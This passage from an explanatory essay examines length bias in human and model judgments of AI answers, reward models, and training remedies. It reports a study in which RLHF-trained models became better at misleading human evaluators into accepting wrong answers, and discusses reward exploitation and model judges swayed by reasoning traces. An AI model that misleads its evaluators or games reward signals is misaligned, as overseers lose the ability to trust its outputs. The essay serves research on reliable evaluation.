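|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.85 | 70% |
| 100 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 61% |
| 200 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 51% |
| 300 | 1.22 | −0.37 | 41% |

The incorrect answer gets the higher score once it is about 210 words longer than the correct one. The formula extrapolates this from the annotators' choices between answers that differed by 100 words, and may extrapolate too far. Yang and colleagues found no evidence that lawyers responded more to larger differences in length. The lawyers chose the better version, which was nearly always the longer one, in 64.0% of the pairs with the smallest differences and 65.7% of those with the largest. Real reward models are neural networks and can learn a curve instead of a straight line, but their training data does little to constrain their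 scores for answers unlike those it contains.

Training can then exaggerate the preference. Developers usually reward a model for high scores and penalise it for drifting away from its original behaviour, with a number called β setting the strength of the penalty. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard result for a fully trained model:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(r ÷ β)

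Suppose the model was originally equally likely to write either of two equally good answers, one 100 words longer than the other. If β is 1, the trained model writes the longer answer 60% of the time, as often as the annotators chose it. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so it writes the longer answer 98% of the time. A small β can therefore greatly amplify a weak preference among annotators.

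### Length in recent preference data

By 2024, researchers had found that learned rewards were often higher for longer responses and that training on these rewards made models wordier. Recent data still show a preference for length, but it is often modest.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed 127,092 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. After adjustment for formatting, language and the identity of the models, an answer that was one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning (95% interval 5.7% to 10.6%), so it would win about 52% of the time against an otherwise evenly matched answer. Bold text and varied vocabulary were more strongly associated with winning, with 11.0% and 16.8% higher odds respectively.

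The association with length was stronger among shorter answers (44.6%) than among longer ones (6.3%). This makes sense if people mainly want an answer to be long enough, but readers who treat length as a sign of quality might also stop being impressed at some point. Compar:IA doesn't record what voters know about the topic, so its data can't be used to test whether novices cause the effect. Longer answers also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so the way the analysis divides the effect between length and formatting is somewhat arbitrary.

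*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) likewise found only a weak tendency for people to choose longer responses. More worryingly, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers in its clinical comparisons were systematically longer and tended to score worse on criteria that matter for safety. But this doesn't establish that people chose the less safe answers because of their length.

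People may also rely on length more for some questions than others. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), the weight of length in people's ratings rose by 1.38 points for each standard deviation of prompt length, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial topics. The argument would predict the first result if longer prompts pose problems that are harder to check, but people who write long prompts may simply be asking for more.

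### What reward models reward

A reward model may not match the annotators' preferences. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how superficial features such as verbosity correlated with the answers that reward models and people chose. The average correlation was +0.36 for reward models and −0.12 for people, so the reward models favoured features that people, if anything, slightly disliked. This seems to be partly because the features were unevenly distributed between the chosen and rejected answers in the training data. A reward model can learn such a pattern even if annotators chose for other reasons.

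Several newer reward models have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. It measured how often each model scored a correct solution above an incorrect one of about 184 words, first with a correct solution of about 171 words and then with a wordier version of about 477. A model that scored solutions only on correctness would do equally well both times.

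None of the five models did. The oldest did no better than chance on solutions of ordinary length, but usually favoured the correct solution when it was wordy. Several of the newer models penalised wordiness and could prefer a concise wrong solution to a long correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for long answers, and apparently overcorrected.

The premise that reward models learn to prefer length therefore describes older models better than current ones. Applying the argument to a current model requires testing its reward model first, because the bias could favor either longer or shorter responses.

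### What training does to wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) provide the best-known evidence that RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. For a question-answering task, they trained a model with a reward derived from public votes on chatbot answers. For a programming task, the reward came from unit tests, which automatically check whether code works. People then had a few minutes (e.g., three to ten) to decide whether a model's answer was correct. After training, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on question answering and 18.3% on programming, although the models had become no better at either task.

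This supports the argument's conclusion more than the steps leading to it. The programming result can't come from a reward learned from annotators' preferences, because the reward came from unit tests. Wen and colleagues gave their subjects little time, so they may have missed errors they knew enough to find. The increases alone also don't show whether the trained models persuaded people by writing more or in some other way.

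Not every reward model has this effect. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of a recent reward model. When they did not correct for length, the small model's factual accuracy and expressed confidence stayed about the same. The researchers did not test whether people found its wrong answers more convincing.

### Training without annotators

Many reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a program can check. In one such training stage, *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave a model 1.0 points for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and 0.2 for putting the answer in a valid format. No annotator judged the reasoning trace, so a preference for long explanations could not affect the reward. Traces might still get longer with this training, but only because longer ones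 more often end in a correct answer or because of some quirk of the training method.

Such a reward doesn't depend on the reasoning, so a model can receive the full reward for a correct answer reached through a bad argument or a lucky shortcut, as Li and colleagues point out. They also found that this training can make models less likely to say that a question has no answer. These problems are different in kind from the one the length rule would cause.

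Annotators may also see only the final answer. Compar:IA's data can store a model's hidden reasoning separately from the text that voters judge, and Zilinskas and colleagues analysed only the visible text. When annotators don't see the reasoning, their preference for length could reward long answers and explanations but would affect the hidden reasoning only indirectly.

Judgments of reasoning traces can still enter training through other models. Before training their model on checked answers, Li and colleagues trained it on about 70,000 comparisons in which a larger model judged reasoning traces. They worried that the judge might favour longer reasoning or stronger models, so they included pairs in which a smaller model was right and a larger one wrong.

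### When models are the judges

Developers increasingly use models in place of annotators because models are cheaper and faster. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (Tu, Ni and Bi, 2026), ten models judged answers to 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had written the answers, and 23.2% were correct. When the judges could also see the reasoning trace, Qwen3-8B accepted 88.0% of the answers, up from 57.8%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 18.8%, down from 43.0%.

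The table separates right answers from wrong ones, using rates worked out from the published figures.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, no trace | Right answers accepted, trace | Wrong answers accepted, no trace | Wrong answers accepted, trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 96% | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 83% | 30% | 29% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 91% | 75% | 45% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91% | 56% | 29% | 8% |

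With the trace, Qwen3-8B accepted nearly every answer. Claude became stricter with all the answers, and because three quarters of them were wrong, the share of its verdicts that were correct rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. It did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the gap between its acceptance rates for the two fell from 62 percentage points to 48. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 had a wider gap with the trace than without it, at 52 points compared with 46.

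On easy school mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B accepted 99.0% of the answers when it saw the traces, and the share of its verdicts that were correct rose from 75.2% to 94.6%. Because 94% of the answers were correct, this gain reflects the same tendency to accept answers too readily, not skill at checking them.

Tu and colleagues compare the weak judges to people with limited expertise, who may fall for a fluent explanation, and the strong judges to experts. The parallel is suggestive, but strong and weak models differ in much more than knowledge. The strong judges could also be swayed. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, every judge accepted more answers after seeing them.

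Tu and colleagues came closer to varying the length of a trace, rather than just its presence, when they inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. Qwen3-8B's acceptance rate fell from 91.0% to 61.0% when the sentences came at the start of the trace and to 86.0% when they came at the end. GPT-4o's fell from 48.6% to 18.4% and 39.2%, respectively. The extra length made these traces less convincing, presumably because the added sentences were so obviously out of place. Padding that repeats relevant points, as in the peer-review trial, might have a different effect.

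Judge models also differ in whether they tend to choose longer or shorter answers. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of worked solutions to problems that included images. In 650 of the pairs, one solution was much longer than the other, and the longer one was correct exactly half the time. GPT-5, without extended reasoning, chose the longer solution in about 67% of these pairs, while Qwen3-VL-4B chose it in about 32%.

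Chen and colleagues had 20 judges choose between a bare correct answer and a worked solution that was wrong. All 20 usually chose the wrong solution, and GPT-5 picked the correct answer only 9% of the time. Every model that wrote the solutions had got these questions wrong, so the judges probably couldn't work out the answers either. They chose the option that came with reasons, as annotators do when they can't check an answer.

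Replacing annotators with models may therefore introduce a different bias in place of the annotators' own. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared short stories by DeepSeek-R1 with stories by DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the same training in reasoning. R1 got 42.9% of the readers' votes, but a panel of model judges preferred its story in 95% of the pairs. Neither the readers nor the judges saw any reasoning, so the judges' preference was based on the stories themselves.

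### Remedies and what they cost

One remedy is to have annotators compare only answers of similar length. If A and B are equally long, the length term cancels out of r_A − r_B, so a preference for length can't affect the choice. But such comparisons give the reward model no information about how to treat length, so length may still affect its scores by accident. Perhaps for this reason, *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* combines length-balanced sampling with an explicit length penalty.

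Matching also throws data away, sometimes nearly all of it. In the lawyers' original comparisons, the better version was almost never the shorter one, so a researcher would have had few pairs to balance the rest. A researcher can instead have a model rewrite answers to a set length, but that changes the content too.

A second approach is to estimate the effect of length and subtract it. In the invented example, this would mean deducting 0.41 points per 100 words. But the estimate also includes the effect of anything longer answers do better, so if half of the 0.41 points reflect useful detail, the deduction penalises that detail.

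Zilinskas and colleagues checked whether corrections of this kind make a ranking of models match their ability more closely. For 38 models, they compared the ranking from votes with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The rank correlation was 0.72 for the raw votes, 0.70 after correcting for formatting, and 0.64 after correcting for formatting, length and language together. The full correction moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places, and there is no evidence that it moved them in the right direction. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the raw and the corrected rankings.

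Fein and colleagues correct the reward model by editing its internal activations (lists of numbers). They record the activations for wordy and concise correct solutions to the same problems, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction that represents wordiness. They then remove the component along that direction before the model computes its score. This narrowed the gap between the scores of wordy and concise solutions, both in the older model, which scored wordy ones higher, and in the newer models, which scored them lower. It didn't make the models less accurate on ordinary solutions. The method needs few labelled examples and no retraining. But the tests used school mathematics, where the extra words clearly add nothing, and the method would be harder to justify where length and quality are difficult to separate.

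Correcting for length during training can have side effects. When Lamparth and colleagues deducted points for every 100 tokens (roughly, word fragments), their small model wrote shorter answers. It also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, though its scores on multiple-choice questions held steady. Steyvers and colleagues found that confident wording sways people strongly, so the penalty may have replaced one misleading cue with a worse one. The reward model belonged to the newer group that Fein and colleagues tested. Several models in that group already penalised wordiness, so a further penalty may have been especially likely to cause problems. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for removing biases of this kind, and found none that reported enough evidence to show it had removed a bias without creating another.

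The remedy that follows most directly from the 1985 claim is to hire annotators who know the subject. This should improve accuracy if the pattern in Wu and Aji's data holds for real expertise, but it is expensive. Yang and colleagues value their lawyers' 242 hours at about $48,500, or roughly $16 per judgment. Length evidently still influenced the lawyers' judgments.

Knowledgeable annotators might do better with a list of specific criteria than with an overall choice. Yang and colleagues also had the lawyers score each version against a detailed rubric. The better version came out ahead only 54.2% of the time, compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons, and each evaluation took more than twice as long. But the better version was nearly always longer, so a method that relied less on length would have looked worse in this test. Yang and colleagues estimate that the lawyers' direct comparisons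 would have favoured the better version about 57% of the time if length had given neither side an advantage. That estimate comes from a different selection of pairs, but it is close enough to 54.2% that the rubric's lower score may be almost entirely due to relying less on length.
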